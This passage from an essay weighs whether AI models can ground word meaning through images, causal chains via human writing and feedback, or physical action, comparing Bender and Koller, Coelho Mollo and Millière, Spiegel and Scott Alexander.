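Bender and Koller's claim therefore needs qualifying. Text and unpaired photographs contain enough information to match many words with the right kinds of thing, at least when the texts describe visible scenes. If the octopus had an album of unlabelled photographs, it could do better than chance at picking out the coconut. Bender and Koller could reply that the researchers supplied the assumption that the texts and photographs are about the same things. They similarly argue that a system can learn what computer code does from tests included in the code only if its developers have built in the ability to interpret the tests. But the assumption about texts and photographs is very weak, and a system that starts with it can match many words correctly.

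None of this comes close to answering the question about the dogs, because matching "dog" with dogs isn't enough to count the ones that are jumping. Nobody has shown that such coarse matching can support an answer. The matching also has little to do with communicative intent, which is what Bender and Koller mean by meaning. They discuss programs that learn to translate without paired sentences, and say that if these became as accurate as ordinary systems, the surprising conclusion would be that translation doesn't require understanding. They could also say that matching words with pictures doesn't require it.

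### What makes a representation about something?

Similar arrangements also don't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem from philosophy. Suppose something inside a network becomes active for cats and for small dogs at dusk. It could represent cats and be wrong about the dogs, or represent "cat or small dog at dusk" and be right every time. Correlations can't decide between the two, even if another network has the same ones. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data share structure, but rejects the idea that they are converging on reality itself, because reality isn't a representation.

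The older form of this worry is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, because every definition consists of more unknown symbols. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought combining them with neural networks could solve the problem. A network that learns to attach names to photographs is at least a step in that direction.

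The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about networks that compute with vectors. They point out that people use "grounding" for five different things, which the word "coconut" can illustrate:

- Referential grounding connects the word, or a vector for it, to actual coconuts.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to how coconuts look and feel and to the movements for cracking one open.
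- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "palm" and "milk".
- Communicative grounding is the shared understanding between two speakers of which coconut they mean.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts, such as a database entry on coconuts.

A language model clearly has relational grounding, and a network trained on images has at least some sensorimotor grounding. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the problem is about referential grounding, which requires the right causal and historical relations to the world. Tree rings show why history matters. They carry information about past rainfall, but nothing shaped them for that purpose, so they can't misrepresent it. If training shapes part of a network to track cats, it is an error when that part responds to a dog. This also offers a possible solution to the disjunction problem, which is to explain why that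 part represents cats rather than cats or dogs.

They think some language models meet this standard without images. People see coconuts and write about them, so a causal chain runs from coconuts, through their writing, to the model. Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the raters prefer true answers, training favours internal states that track facts about the world, not just about text.

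Learning from images doesn't guarantee reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models trained on image-caption pairs give a picture and a text similar representations because the two tend to occur together in the training data. A language model learns that "coconut" and "palm" are related in the same way, but from words alone. Training on images is like letting the octopus tap a second cable that carries pixel values. The training rewards the model for predicting which text people put next to which picture, and that isn't obviously the same as being right about what the picture shows.

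Training on captions is more like training on human feedback than it seems. Most captions that mention a dog do so because somebody saw one, so a model has to track dogs to match captions to images well. Human raters can prefer an answer merely because it sounds convincing. If their approval can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, there is no obvious reason why millions of captions couldn't.

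The theory also suggests, oddly, that a vision transformer with better representations may have a weaker claim to reference. A ViT trained on ImageNet seems a good candidate for reference, since cats cause the patterns in the photographs and training kept the weights that distinguish cats from other things. DINOv3 represents objects better in many ways, but its training only rewards it for matching different crops of a picture, so it is less clear that any part of it has the function of tracking cats. Coelho Mollo and Millière might accept this, because they say that a grounded representation isn't yet understanding.

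### Does a system have to act in the world?

Benjamin Spiegel, a computer science PhD candidate at Brown University, thinks adding images to language models is the wrong approach altogether. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Spiegel argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as broadly capable as a person, must be able to repair a car or prepare food. Sweeping a floor, unlike playing Othello, can't be done entirely with pen and paper, so AGI needs a grasp of the physical world that goes beyond what people can put into words. Spiegel expects this to come from having a body and interacting with things.

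Spiegel has two main objections to models that combine several kinds of data. First, they usually place pictures and text in one shared vector space, although a picture can have many correct captions and an instruction can be carried out in many ways. Second, the shared vector leaves out a lot, so separate decoders have to fill in the details of an image or a sentence, perhaps inconsistently. Koepke and colleagues' results support the first objection, since vision and language models arrange fine details differently. But both objections are to particular designs. Spiegel suggests processing images, text and video with a single perception system and producing text and movements with a single action system. Models that train on text and images together from the start already do part of this.

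Bender and Koller also think interaction matters, and cite evidence from children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Television pairs words with pictures, so that pairing wasn't enough for these children. Joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it, seems to help.

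This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines. CLIP learned to name objects from captioned pictures without interacting with anyone, though interaction may be much more efficient and may be necessary for working out what a speaker intends. Spiegel's argument is stronger for physical skills. Current robot models control movements, but they learn largely from recordings, so Spiegel could say they copy the results of interaction instead of learning from it.

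### What the training task can tell us

Spiegel also suspects that language models rely on a huge collection of special rules that amounts to "a model of syntax". For example, "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical but absurd, and someone who had never seen either object could still learn to reject it by memorising a rule that apples go in fridges and not the reverse. Spiegel reasons that training on next-token prediction rewards whatever predicts well, and such rules may be easier to learn than a model of the world.

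This is close to the view that Scott Alexander criticised in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on next-token prediction. Besides the comparison with evolution, he draws on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will deliver next. If the theory is right, people are predictors in the same sense as language models, and calling either one a predictor doesn't show that it lacks a model of the world.

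As an example of what happens inside a network, Alexander describes how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by a kind of rotation. This is a calculation rather than a memorised list of which tokens tend to follow which. Spiegel cites evidence on the other side, from a network trained on Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from inside the network, but it had also learned shortcuts, such as treating one square as empty if its move hadn't appeared before a certain other move, a rule that fails in some games. Both examples concern small, well-defined problems. They show that learning to predict can produce real calculations as well as unreliable shortcuts, so researchers have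 to look inside a network to find out which it uses for a given task.

None of this answers Bender and Koller's argument, which is about what information the training data contain, regardless of how the network processes them. A person's sense-data about a tiger come from the tiger, while a language model's tokens come from people writing about tigers. Alexander leaves this difference for a later essay. The comparison with the brain fits image models such as masked autoencoders better than language models, because the light in a photograph came from the scene.

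### Where they really disagree

Suppose an assistant correctly says that a new photograph shows two dogs jumping. Under Bender and Koller's argument, it can have learned something about what "dog" and "jumping" mean, because its training connected words with pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not take the correct answer as enough to show this, and would want to know what the training had shaped the model's internal states to do. Spiegel could accept the answer and still doubt that the system could catch one of the dogs. Alexander would object only if someone dismissed the answer because the model had learned by predicting tokens.

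Much of the dispute is therefore about which ability should be called "meaning", but two disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the definitions. The first is whether other people's words can connect a system to the world. Bender and Koller deny this for a system trained only to predict text, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal chain through writers and raters can be enough. The experiments with unpaired data slightly support the second view because they show that text preserves some of the structure of the visible world, but they can't show which theory of reference is right.

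The other disagreement is whether a system can learn enough about the physical world from recordings or has to act in it. Researchers can answer this one with experiments that test whether models trained on video and robot recordings can handle objects and situations the recordings didn't cover.

When a person sees a cat, the brain receives only nerve signals set off by light from the cat. A critic who says that pixels are only more form therefore has to explain how such signals can connect a person to the world if pixels can't connect a network to it. The obvious explanation is that people also move around, handle things and talk to each other about what they see. That may be right, but the objection is then that the network doesn't act, rather than that it manipulates text.
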